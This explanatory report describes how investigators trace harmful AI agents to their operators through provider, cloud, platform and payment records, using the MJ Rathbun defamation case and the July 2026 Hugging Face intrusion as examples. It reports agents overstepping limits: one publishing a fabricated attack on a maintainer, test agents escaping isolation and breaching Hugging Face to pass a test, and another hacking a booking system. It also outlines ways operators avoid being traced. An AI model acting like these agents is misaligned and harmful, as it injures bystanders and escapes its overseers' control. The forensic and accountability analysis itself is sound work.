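# Tracing Harmful AI Agents to the People Who Run Them Through Provider Records

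## Why a visible harm often leads to no name

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and acts on outside systems without anyone approving each step. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) defines it more plainly as a system that works on its own to handle tasks for people. When an agent defames someone or breaks into a computer, the victim usually has the post or the server log but doesn't know who started the agent. If anyone has that person's name, it is in the customer records of the companies whose services the agent used. Tracing an agent means getting from the harm to those records, and then to a person.

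A case from February 2026 shows most of the difficulties. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands the change vouches for it. An agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change through its account on GitHub, where matplotlib is developed, and Shambaugh closed the request under that rule. The agent then published an 1,100-word attack on him by name, which he described in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog under that title. The agent had searched his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him, and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. It also made up some details. By Shambaugh's rough count, a quarter of the comments he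 saw online took the agent's side.

Nobody knew whose agent it was. It ran on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own machines, so there was no central company to contact. The AI Incident Database's entry for the case, *Incident 1373*, dates the attack to 11 February and lists both the deployer and the underlying model as unknown.

Outsiders did find some evidence. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reports that the agent's GitHub account listed a Gmail address, and that the reporter wrote to it and got no answer. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's public activity from GitHub. Shambaugh put the data online. They show the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, with the attack about 8 hours in. This pattern is decent evidence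 that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show whose software it was.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the whole thing a social experiment. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* and Shambaugh's fourth post, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator also switched between several models from several companies, so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing. These are ordinary precautions, which is part of the problem, because a careful hobbyist can end up with the same setup as a person with something to hide.

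Shambaugh had earlier asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to prove it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Passing this test proves control of an account, but someone can do it without giving a name. He later found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt.

### What the companies could have shown

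The operator's precautions hid their identity from the public, but several companies must still have had records. A GitHub spokesperson told The Register that the site allows a "machine account" if its holder supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the account does. GitHub also hosted the website that carried the attack. The model providers had to receive the agent's text to answer it, and there should also be a payment record unless the operator used only free services.

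It was worth finding out both who ran the agent and what that person had told it to do. Some companies were better placed than others to help answer these questions.

| Company | Who ran the agent | What the operator told it |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Email address, sign-in times, network addresses | Little beyond the agent's own code, comments and posts |
| Google, for the Gmail address | Sign-up details, sign-in times, network addresses | Little, unless the operator used the mailbox to send instructions |
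| Model providers | Account details, means of payment | Prompts and responses, including the operator's messages |
| Cloud host, if the virtual machine ran on a rented computer | Customer and billing details | Possibly the agent's files, while the machine existed |
| Payment company | Name of the card or bank account holder | Nothing |

The row for the cloud host is conditional because a virtual machine can run just as well on a home computer, in which case there is no hosting customer to look up. The payment company's records are in some ways the best source for the operator's name, but they are the least useful for everything else. Only the model providers were likely to hold much information about both the operator's identity and the agent's activity, and the operator had spread that activity across several of them.

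### What a name would have left open

Before the operator appeared, people argued mostly about whether a human had ordered the attack, and the operator's statement did not settle it. The operator described giving the agent a broad job (find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes, and blog about it) and then replying to its reports in five or ten words, often just telling it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published.

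Shambaugh then estimated the odds of three explanations. He gave a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction or approval. He gave a 20% chance that the operator ordered the post, or expected it and allowed it. He gave the remaining 5% to a human posing as an agent, who either wrote the post by hand or generated it in an ordinary chat session.

The evidence that the agent acted autonomously is circumstantial, but some of it is good. Two posts of about a thousand words each, full of research and factual errors, appeared back to back, faster than a person could have written them by hand. The agent's prose had the usual marks of machine writing, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes, a wandering argument and a different style of apostrophe. The agent also apologised afterwards and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll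 were directing it.

Other parts of the case depend on the operator's word. OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called the "soul" document, and the operator published what was supposedly this agent's. It contained lines such as "Don't stand down" and told the agent it was a programming god. The document would explain a lot if it is genuine, but Shambaugh acknowledged that the operator might have made the whole thing up. The operator could message the agent at any time during the 59 hours, could upload to its website, and left it running for six days after the attack without explaining why. As for the 5%, Shambaugh cited an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

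These estimates are guesses by Shambaugh, who was the target. Even after the operator had come forward, he saw a one-in-four chance that a human had written, ordered or approved the attack. If the operator had signed the statement with a legal name, Shambaugh would have known whom to hold to account. But the name would have done little to change his estimate, because he had no record of anything the agent or its operator did away from GitHub.

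Prompt logs might have settled whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent acted alone. According to its soul document, the agent begins each session with no memory and rereads its files, and anything a hosted model reads has to reach the provider as input. The logs for the eight hours before the attack should therefore have contained the soul document as it then stood, any message from the operator, and the model's draft of the post. They would include the order if the operator gave it through the agent, and no human message between the news of the rejection and the draft if the agent acted alone.

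Logs might even have helped to divide the 75% between two explanations. Shambaugh could not tell whether the operator had written a combative soul document or the agent, which could edit the file, had gradually made it combative. The operator didn't know when the line about not standing down was added, but a series of dated prompts would have shown this to within about a session.

Because the operator rotated providers, any one company's log might have lacked the relevant records. If a person had typed the post and uploaded it directly, no log would have contained a prompt for it. The absence of a matching draft would have been evidence of that, but only if every log was available.

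### From act to operator

In this report, the operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and controls its instructions. A provider is any company whose service the agent uses and whose records may identify the operator, including model providers, cloud hosts, payment companies and platforms such as GitHub. The account holder is the person or organisation named on an account with a provider.

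A trace then runs along a chain: act, outside evidence, account, account holder, operator.

The act is the harm itself, here the post of 11 February. Outside evidence is whatever the act leaves that the victim or a bystander can collect, such as the text, the time, a network address or a username. Someone then has to trace that evidence to a particular account at a particular provider. In the Rathbun case, half of this step was easy because the GitHub account was publicly visible. The accounts that supplied the models were not, and Shambaugh could not tell which companies to ask. Most agents will have both kinds of account, some used to act in public and others used to pay for the model.

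Getting from the account to its holder is a matter of looking up a registration, and the answer is only as good as what the provider asked for when the customer signed up. A working email address was enough for GitHub. Getting from the holder to the operator can also fail, because people share accounts, lose their passwords to thieves, or open accounts for an employer. (Whether the law holds either of them responsible is a separate matter again.)

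Some agents run without an account at a model provider. They use openly downloadable models on personal computers, where no outside company logs the prompts. Shambaugh pointed out that the large AI companies' safety measures do nothing about these models. Investigators tracing such an agent have to rely on records from the platforms, hosts and payment companies it used.

### Acts without accounts, accounts without acts

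The hardest step is usually connecting outside evidence to the model account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a paper by security researchers mostly at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, explains that the victim and the model provider hold separate pieces of evidence with nothing to connect them, which it calls the observability gap. The victim sees the harmful act, the username and perhaps the network traffic, none of which identifies the provider, let alone the customer. The provider logs the input, output, time, session and account for each call to its model, but it cannot see what the agent then does in the world or the software the operator has wrapped around the model.

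One example is an agent that a company uses to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that making customers feel guilty keeps them from leaving, and it escalates until its messages amount to harassment. The recipient has every message but doesn't know which account at the model provider is behind them. The provider has the account and its long series of requests to draft customer emails, but these are mixed in with the requests of all its other customers.

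"Accounts without acts" slightly overstates how little the provider can see. If a hosted model wrote the attack on Shambaugh, then the text, or something very close to it, passed through some company's servers as output. But the company had no reason to look for it, because it could not see that the text had been posted on a public website, or that the man it named existed and objected. Shambaugh had a reason to look but no access to the logs.

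Even a company that runs its own agents can miss what they do. The Washington Post reported in October 2026 that an informal network of outside researchers had found dozens of instances of agents probing and breaking into websites, and that the companies that built the agents had at first missed some of this activity (reprinted in WCBM's *Citizen Sleuths Expose the Rogue AI Big Tech Hid*, 2026). These companies were both model provider and operator, so they had no customer to identify, but they were still slow to connect the activity to their logs. Similarly, when an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face that year, the two companies investigated separately before they connected their investigations. Chocron and colleagues propose that an investigator plant a distinctive marker in something the agent will read, then ask the provider to search for it.

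### How far this differs from tracing a person

While the operator was still silent, Shambaugh wrote that agents like this one offered "zero traceability". That was about right for what a victim can do online, but it goes too far as a general claim. Chocron and colleagues hold that agents are no more anonymous than people, because they use the same accounts and networks and leave much the same metadata. Human attackers also hide behind throwaway email addresses. The researchers say existing methods are good enough for a single incident, and that an investigator with legal powers can trace an agent to a person through platform records, infrastructure logs and payment trails.

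An agent on a hosted model is in one respect easier to trace than a human, because it sends its working text to a company that can tie each call to an account. A person can write a smear without leaving any record of how they came to write it.

Investigators can learn something about a human from other clues, such as working hours and writing style, but these are less useful for finding the person who runs an agent. The Rathbun agent worked around the clock, and when Shambaugh plotted its activity by time of day, he concluded that the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake and posting things for it to answer. Its prose pointed to a language model, but not to any particular user of one.

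Chocron and colleagues argue that the problem is urgent because agents can cause harm quickly, in large volumes, and without anyone intending it. Each trace today requires a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents can generate incidents faster than people can work through them. They compare this to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, where submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog kept growing. The comparison is a fair example of a manual process being overwhelmed, but it does not measure harm by agents. Neither does their other figure, a projection by the consultancy Gartner that 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026.

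A proper count of such harms may not exist. Matias (2026), who studies online communities at Cornell University, cited the Shambaugh case in a November post and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by agents. Shambaugh argues that a malicious person who could once ruin a few lives at a time could reach thousands with a hundred agents.

Unintended harm is the stronger argument, and it doesn't depend on a forecast. Unlike a human attacker, an agent's operator may not know about the attack. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* describes an agent that removed another participant while trying to move its user up the waiting list, which the user presumably didn't intend. In a case like that, the trace may only need to reach someone who can switch the agent off. With MJ Rathbun, that took most of a week. GitHub could have suspended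 the account at any time, but stopping the agent itself was up to its operator, whom nobody outside could identify. In the meantime, the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

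## What each provider's records contain

GitHub and the model companies must each have had some kind of record of whoever ran MJ Rathbun. The customer typed part of that record into a form and may have lied. The company checked another part, usually by sending a code to an email address or phone, and occasionally by asking for a passport. The rest comes from the company's servers, which log the time and network address of a visit whether or not the visitor told the truth. Two accounts with the same fields can therefore differ greatly in how much they help identify the person behind them.

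### Model providers

When someone opens an account, OpenAI collects a name, contact details, a date of birth and payment information, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). It also logs the network address, browser, device identifiers and time of each visit. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists nearly the same data, with a phone number at sign-up. The email address has to work because the company writes to it, but the name can often be false because nobody checks it. However, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes government ID checks for certain models and products, though customers who fail them keep the access they already had.

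Operators of agents rarely type to the model themselves. Their software calls it through an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests from one program to another. The provider uses an API key, a long secret string, to identify whom to charge for each call. The account holder creates the key on the provider's website, and the provider stores which organisation and project it belongs to. The operator copies the key into the agent's settings, and the agent's software sends it with every request. The provider looks up the key, runs the model if the key is valid, and adds the usage to that customer's total. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, each response includes the name of the organisation and a unique request ID.

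The link between a call and an account is therefore about as reliable as the provider's billing, but it does not establish who made the call. OpenAI treats the key as a bearer credential, so anyone who has it can use it, including a thief.

Each OpenAI request ID identifies a single call, and OpenAI recommends that customers save these IDs, so they could help an investigator who obtains the agent's own files. Customers can also attach a label of up to 512 characters to a call. OpenAI logs the label so that its support staff can later check whether and when the call arrived.

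The record of a key's creation may contain more information about the person who created it than the records of all the calls that followed. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* documents a log of about fifty kinds of event in a customer's organisation, including logins, new keys and new users. If someone acted through a browser, the entry can give the time to the second, the user's email address and the network address. If a program acted, the entry can give the key's tracking ID and the user or service account that the key belongs to. A service account is an identity for software, and its entry has an ID but no email address.

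An agent's API calls come from wherever the agent runs, which may be a rented machine. But a person probably logged in to create the API key, perhaps from home and perhaps months before the harm, with no particular reason to be careful.

Investigators and courts divide these records into subscriber information and content. Subscriber information means basic identifying records: name, address, session times, network addresses and means of payment. Content is the substance of a communication, which for a model provider means prompts and responses. The companies use much the same division in their reports on government requests, where OpenAI counts names, email addresses, payment information and transaction history as non-content, and Anthropic counts prompts and responses as content.

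By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API use. These can contain prompts, responses, and the outputs of classifiers, which automatically score text for signs of misuse. OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing information as a separate category, "system data". It lets some approved customers keep their prompts and responses out of the logs, but it still has their account and billing records.

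Anthropic has similar agreements with some customers but still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. In principle, an investigator could learn that a customer's call had set off a classifier but not be able to read it.

A smaller gap is that OpenAI keeps no abuse monitoring log for its audio transcription service, so an agent that used it to transcribe what victims said on the phone would leave no copy of their words there. The words would probably still appear in another log, in the prompt to the model that decided what to say next. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a store outside the API logs, which holds transcripts of sessions on users' own machines in apps such as the coding agent Claude Code. These transcripts follow separate rules.

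#### What the provider sees of an agent's actions

A language model only produces outputs, so other software has to translate them into actions and translate the results back into inputs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness.

Anthropic's instructions for developers describe how an agent carries out an action such as deleting a file. The model's response contains a structured request to run a command. The operator's own program reads the request, runs the command, and sends the result back to the model as its next input. Anthropic publishes ready-made formats for running commands, editing files and controlling a browser, but the operator's program still carries out the operation.

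The model provider sees the command the model requested and whatever the operator's program reported afterwards. It can't tell from these whether the program ran the command, altered it first, or invented the result. Chocron and colleagues point out that the operator's software can also rewrite outside material before it reaches the model. A logged request to message 400 people is good evidence of what the agent was trying to do, but someone else's records are needed to show that 400 people received a message.

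The exception is a tool that the provider runs itself. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of web search, which runs on Anthropic's servers, so the company has first-hand knowledge of the search. OpenAI also offers containers, which are small isolated computing environments on its own machines where a model can run code. It discards a container's files when the container expires.

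#### Customers of customers, and the problem of looking someone up

The account at the model provider may belong to a business with thousands of users. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that such a business send with each call a "safety identifier", a stable code for the individual user. It advises the business to create the code by hashing the user's email address or ID, which scrambles it in a way that is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then block one user without learning who they are. An investigator with the code would have to ask the business which user it matches.

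A company can also hold information that it can't search by. In its instructions for civil subpoenas, OpenAI (2026) warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, network address, street address or phone number alone, and gives an email address as an example of what would help. Its policy for government agencies similarly requires enough information to identify the account unambiguously (OpenAI, 2026). A network address in OpenAI's records may therefore help confirm a suspicion about an account even if it can't be used to find that account.

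### Cloud hosts

A cloud host rents out computers, mostly virtual machines. Its records on a customer, or tenant, are much like a model provider's and include an email address, a phone number, a billing address and a payment card. The host typically checks the email address and phone number by sending a code, and the card by making a small temporary charge. Most tenants of the large hosts never show an identity document.

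The host adds a record of which tenant had which network address. Public registries list the company that holds each block of addresses. Anyone can therefore find out that an attack came from a machine at, for example, Amazon Web Services (AWS), but only AWS can identify the tenant that was using the address.

The customer using a public address can change over time. When a customer stops a virtual machine on AWS, the company takes back the machine's public address, unless the customer has reserved it, and can give it to someone else. The machine then gets a different address when it restarts. Since February 2024, AWS has charged by the hour for public IPv4 addresses, the older and scarcer type, so it has a commercial reason to know who held each one and when.

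An address is of little use without an exact time, because it can pass from one tenant to another within minutes. For example, one tenant might hold an address from 14:02 to 14:31 and another take it over at 14:40. If the victim's clock is ten minutes out, an attack reported at "about half past two" could have come from either tenant. A log in local time with no time zone is worse, because the provider may check a time hours away from the attack and identify an unrelated tenant.

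#### Shared addresses

Even with an exact time, an internet address may not identify a single customer, because home and mobile internet companies often put many customers behind one address. They tell customers apart by port number, a second number that accompanies the address in each connection. There are 65,536 port numbers, so a company that gives each household a block of 1,000 can put about 60 households behind one address. If a website logged only the address and time, investigators can't tell from its log which of those households connected.

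The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, recommended in 2011 that websites log the port and a time accurate to the second. The default log formats of Apache and nginx, two of the most common web server programs, still leave the port out.

Rented servers are often easier to identify by IP address, because many have a public address to themselves. But a service that hosts agents for other people may send all of their traffic through the same few addresses. The cloud host will then identify the agent service as its customer, and the investigator will have to find out which of that service's own customers ran the agent.

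#### Short-lived machines

A script can rent a machine, run an agent on it for ten minutes and then delete the machine. The host can still identify the customer from its billing records, but the machine's contents may be gone. By default, AWS deletes a virtual machine's boot disk when the customer deletes the machine.

An operator who repeatedly sets up machines will often save a machine image, a copy of a prepared disk that can be used to start new machines. The image can outlast every machine made from it. It may contain the agent's instruction file and API keys, and sometimes the login keys that people use to connect to servers. These login keys often end with a comment that many people never notice, containing the username and the name of the computer where the key was made.

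Cloud hosts also offer flow logs, which summarise network connections. An AWS flow log gives the two addresses, the ports, the amount of data, the start and end times, and whether the firewall let the connection through. It does not include what anyone sent. The customer has to switch these logs on, and they go to the customer's own storage, so they are more likely to help a company investigating its own runaway agent than a victim pursuing a fraudster. (The hosts watch their own networks too, but say less in public about what they keep.)

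Logins to the host's control panel are much better evidence of the person behind an agent. AWS records the user, time and network address each time someone logs in or starts or deletes a machine. An operator may run an agent in a data centre in another country but log in from home to check on it.

### Payment companies

Most customers of model providers and cloud hosts pay by card. The seller, or the company that processes cards for it, typically keeps the card type, the last four digits, the expiry date, the billing address and a token that stands in for the full number. The name the customer typed is weak evidence, because the usual address check in the United States compares the numbers in the street address and the ZIP code with the bank's records and often ignores the name. The card is useful mainly because its first six to eight digits identify the bank that issued it.

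US banks have to know who their customers are. The federal customer identification rule, which dates from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, makes a bank obtain four things before it opens an account for an individual:

- a name
- a date of birth
- a residential or business street address, with a few exceptions
- an identification number, which for a US person is a taxpayer number (usually the Social Security number) and for anyone else can be a passport number and the country that issued it

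The bank then has to verify enough of these details to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. It can check a document such as a driving licence, or compare the details with another source such as a credit bureau. For credit cards, the rule lets the bank get the details from a third party instead of the customer.

The bank's file is the best ordinary source of a name because the bank had a legal duty to check the customer's identity. The file can still identify the wrong person, since people open accounts with stolen identities or let others use theirs. A cloud host that accepts the bank's card gets some benefit from the check without seeing the result.

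#### Prepaid cards and stablecoins

Some payments don't lead to such a file. Guidance from US bank regulators in 2016 treats the holder of a reloadable prepaid card as the bank's customer, so the bank has to identify them, but it generally doesn't treat the holder of a non-reloadable gift card that way. If someone buys a gift card with cash, the records show the card number, the shop, the time of activation and later purchases. An investigator who moves quickly might find the buyer in the shop's security footage.

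Stablecoins are digital tokens that their issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Public ledgers show anyone the amount and time of each transfer and the sending and receiving wallets, but a wallet appears only as a string of characters, and anyone can create one without giving a name.

The name is usually in the records of the exchange where someone bought the tokens with ordinary money, because regulated exchanges identify their customers. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, also requires stablecoin issuers to identify people who hold accounts with them. The requirement doesn't cover everyone who later receives the tokens, so an investigator may have to trace a payment back through several wallets to reach a company that has someone's name on record.

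#### Payments made by agents

In 2025 the card networks and Google introduced schemes for agents that buy things. These schemes differ in what they record about the person behind the purchase.

Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. It replaces the card number with a token tied to one registered agent, which works within the permissions the cardholder has given. Visa announced Intelligent Commerce, which uses tokens in a similar way, the same month. In October, Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent cryptographically signs its request to a shop, and the shop checks the signature against a directory of approved agents.

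The shop can tell from the signature which company's agent it is dealing with, such as a particular shopping assistant, but the signature doesn't prove the user's legal name. To establish that name, an investigator would have to follow the token to the bank that issued the card and look at the bank's identification file.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, records more about what the person agreed to, using signed statements that Google calls mandates. In the first published version, a user who is present signs for the exact basket and price. A user who wants the agent to shop alone signs a description of what it may buy, with limits such as price and time. Another mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The user signs with a key on their own device, so the signature is good evidence that someone who could unlock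 the device approved the purchase. The wallet company or bank that registered the device would have to supply the name.

A mandate like this would be very useful in a dispute about whether the human or the agent made a decision, which nobody could settle in the Rathbun case. But it only covers purchases, and an agent can publish a blog post without buying anything. An operator can also avoid the schemes by giving the agent an ordinary card number to type into a checkout page. The bank then sees a normal online purchase and may not know that an agent was involved.

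### Platforms

Platforms tend to ask for the least at sign-up. Under the GitHub terms that took effect in April 2026, a real name is optional unless the customer pays or acts for a company. A human must create every account, including a machine account. Several people are allowed to direct the same machine account, so even its owner's real name may not identify the person who instructed the agent.

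GitHub's privacy statement lists data that it logs in addition to what it asks users for, including network addresses, device types and IDs, session details and the times of requests (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data*, an investigator might get names, email addresses, billing information, the registration date, the network address at registration, and the addresses used to access the account at a particular time. GitHub may also have fuller access logs and the contents of private projects, although it warns that it won't have every item for every account.

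The address at registration is especially valuable for an agent's account. GitHub bans automated sign-ups, so if the operator followed the rules, a human was there that day, even if software has done everything since. (An agent with a browser could presumably break this rule, and the address would then be that of the machine it ran on.)

Device data may connect the agent's account to another one. GitHub uses cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser, partly to identify devices for security and fraud purposes. If someone opened the agent's account in the same browser as their personal account, GitHub might be able to see this. The evidence would be circumstantial, since people share computers, but a personal account often has a real name and years of history. Linked accounts may also help identify the customer. For example, if they sign in to GitHub through Google, Google may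 pass on their name and email address.

Instead of a password, the operator can give the agent an access token, a secret string created through the platform that lets a program act for an account with limited permissions. On GitHub, a program using a personal access token acts as the user who created it. The token works similarly to the model provider's API key and has the same weakness. The platform can identify the account and the machine the program is calling from, but not the person who started the program.

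The name and email address that GitHub shows beside each code change are some of the most visible information and some of the least reliable, because they come from settings on the author's computer, where the author can enter any name and address.

### A fraud run from a rented server

Suppose an agent on a rented server poses as a buyer on an online marketplace. It messages people selling furniture through the site and directs them to a fake page that asks for their bank details. One seller loses money and keeps the messages. The operator gave false names everywhere, but opened the marketplace and cloud accounts from home and paid for the server with their own debit card from a US bank. They opened the model provider account through the rented server and never logged in to it from anywhere else.

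The table lists the records in the order an investigator would probably reach them. The grades rate only how useful each record is for naming a person.

| | Record | Held by | What it gives | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Messages and username | Victim | The marketplace account and the times | Useless |
| 2 | Sign-up form | Marketplace | A false name and a working email address | Weak |
| 3 | Address at registration | Marketplace | The operator's home connection | Strong |
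| 4 | Addresses during use | Marketplace | The server's address, with exact times | Useless |
| 5 | Address assignment | Cloud host | The tenant account and its false name | Weak |
| 6 | Control panel logins | Cloud host | The operator's home connection again | Strong |
| 7 | Card details | Cloud host or its card processor | The bank that issued the card | Weak |
| 8 | Customer identification file | Bank | Legal name, date of birth, address, taxpayer number | Strong |
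| 9 | Server disk or machine image | Cloud host | The agent's instructions and an API key | Weak |
| 10 | Account behind the API key | Model provider | Email address, logins, means of payment | Weak |
| 11 | Prompts and responses | Model provider | What the operator told the agent | Weak |

Several records with poor grades are still necessary. The server's address in row 4 doesn't identify anyone, but the investigator needs it to know which cloud host to ask. Without the exact time, the host might identify the wrong tenant.

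A home connection is graded as strong evidence because the internet company can match it to the person who pays for the line, though a flatmate may also use it. The bank's records narrow this down to an individual, and if both sets of records lead to the same person, the case is much stronger than with either alone.

The model provider comes late because the investigator first needs something that identifies the account in its records. If the provider is OpenAI, the server's address may not be enough to find the account, but the API key on the disk belongs to one customer. Row 10 would be rated strong if the operator had passed an identity check or logged in from home. Row 11 will rarely identify the operator unless they happened to mention their own name, but it is the best evidence in the table of whether they asked for a fraud.

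A more careful operator would change the grades a great deal. If they had logged in only through a VPN, a service that replaces the customer's network address with its own, rows 3 and 6 would lead to the VPN company. If they had paid with a gift card bought for cash, row 8 would probably contain no identification file. The investigator would be left with an email address, whose provider has its own sign-up form and logs. But the operator would have to take these precautions every time, since a single login from home without the VPN could create a strong record. Deleting the server afterwards would remove row 9 and perhaps the easiest route to the model provider, but it wouldn't erase the record of the card payment or the bank's file.

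## Linking an act to an account by comparing records

In the furniture fraud, an investigator could trace the fraud from the marketplace to the cloud host because both companies had recorded the same server address. Most traces depend on matches like this. One party has evidence of the act, another has records of accounts, and the investigator looks for an item that appears in both.

The value of a match depends on how many unrelated people could have left the same item. An API key should belong to one customer, so finding the same key in two places is strong evidence of a link, unless its owner published it by mistake. An account name on a file storage service is similar. A network address with an exact time may narrow the search to one customer or to several dozen households.

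Investigators also compare file hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents, so two companies can check whether they have the same file without showing it to each other. With a modern hash function, two different files will practically never have the same hash. But changing a single character in a file changes the whole hash. An agent can easily write a new script for every target, where a human attacker might reuse an old one, and then no two victims will have matching files. If the file is a popular public tool, its hash will match the copy of everyone who downloaded it.

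A single matching time is weak evidence, but many together can be strong. Suppose an anonymous agent publishes 20 posts, and a model provider checks which of its accounts made a call in the minute before each post. If an unrelated account is active in a proportion *p* of all minutes, and the minutes are independent, it will match all 20 posts by chance with probability *p*²⁰. For an account that is active 10% of the time, this probability is negligible. For an account that is active half the time, it is about one in a million, so a provider with a million such accounts should expect about one false match. A business that calls the model every minute will always match. In practice, the minutes aren't independent, because customers in the same country are busy at the same hours, so there will be more false matches than this calculation gives.

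Relying on several matches of different kinds is therefore much safer. Two companies had three such matches in July 2026, when they worked out that they were investigating the same agents.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet, but they got out and looked for material that would help them pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

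Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analysed with AI in hours instead of days. The company reported the incident to law enforcement, but it still didn't know which model the agents used, or whether it was a hosted model or one that anyone can download. According to a later company timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The record didn't contain the operator's name, even though few victims will ever have such a full record of an attack.

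Customer records at two other companies could easily have led to the wrong people, because they would have named bystanders. The agents had found a leaked credential for somebody's account at a storage company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and they used the account to store attack files and more credentials. They also relayed traffic through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Modal itself also had to worry about blame. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face updated its account of the attack to make clear that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure.

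OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. It did not yet suspect its own models. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity around the internal server that supplied its agents with software packages. Staff connected the activity to the hacking test but had no reason yet to connect it to Hugging Face. They then identified the storage account and preserved its files. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company again to have the credentials replaced.

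This second contact produced the three matches. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same account at Organization 1. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the two companies' disclosures as accounts of one intrusion from opposite ends.

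The credentials were probably the weakest of the three matches. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where any attacker could have found them. OpenAI concluded from this match only that the two companies might be looking at the same incident. The hostname was better evidence because it belonged to a machine that OpenAI ran. The storage account was also good evidence, since two unrelated attackers were unlikely to hijack the same account and use it against the same company in the same week.

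OpenAI arguably had enough information to notice much sooner. An alert on 27 June had led staff to the same test, and they decided not to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity knocked the package server offline. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals, but nobody at OpenAI was looking for an attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face announced one.

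### If the operator had kept quiet

The match took about a day from OpenAI's internal alert, largely because OpenAI cooperated. Without its help, Hugging Face would still have had its log, the hostname and the storage account. It could have asked Organization 1 who owned the account, but would have learned only the name of someone whose credential had leaked.

The hostname would have been the best lead, but it would have shown only that the attack passed through a server at OpenAI. The attack had also passed through the application at Modal, whose owner was not behind it, so OpenAI could have claimed that outsiders had broken into its server too. Hugging Face would have had trouble proving otherwise. The evidence that could settle this was in OpenAI's internal records, which tied particular actions to particular test runs and models.

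An unwilling operator could also have destroyed evidence. OpenAI preserved the files in the storage account before removing them from public view, and it rebuilt the compromised machines on its own network. Such an operator could have removed the files and rebuilt the machines without preserving anything. The police could have demanded the records, but only after learning whom to ask, and some records might have expired by then.

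Most operators are also much less visible than OpenAI. If a private customer had run these agents on a rented server, the hostname might have belonged to a cloud company with millions of tenants. The operator would probably have had no security team to notice the stolen credentials and call the victim.

### How telephone companies trace a robocall

The US telephone network has a standing procedure for tracing robocalls through companies that may not want to help. A robocall uses an automatic dialler or a recorded or artificial voice. It may pass through half a dozen carriers, and the number on the recipient's screen may be false. Each carrier knows only which company sent it the call, as the head of the Industry Traceback Group explained to Congress (Bercu (2025), in *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*).

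The group, run by a telecoms trade association, starts with one suspicious call. It notifies the recipient's carrier, which looks up the company that passed it the call and enters that company's name in an online portal. That company then does the same for the carrier before it. This continues until the group reaches the carrier where the call started or can't trace the call any further. That first carrier can identify the customer who placed the call.

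At first, government investigators needed a separate subpoena for every link, according to *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), a report to Congress by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers. Since 8 January 2024, FCC rules have required carriers to answer each request within 24 hours. Bercu said traces that once took months now take hours or days. In May 2025, West Virginia police investigating an anonymous threat to a high school couldn't tell which phone company to ask. The group identified the originating carrier and the calling number within hours, which helped the police establish that the call wasn't local.

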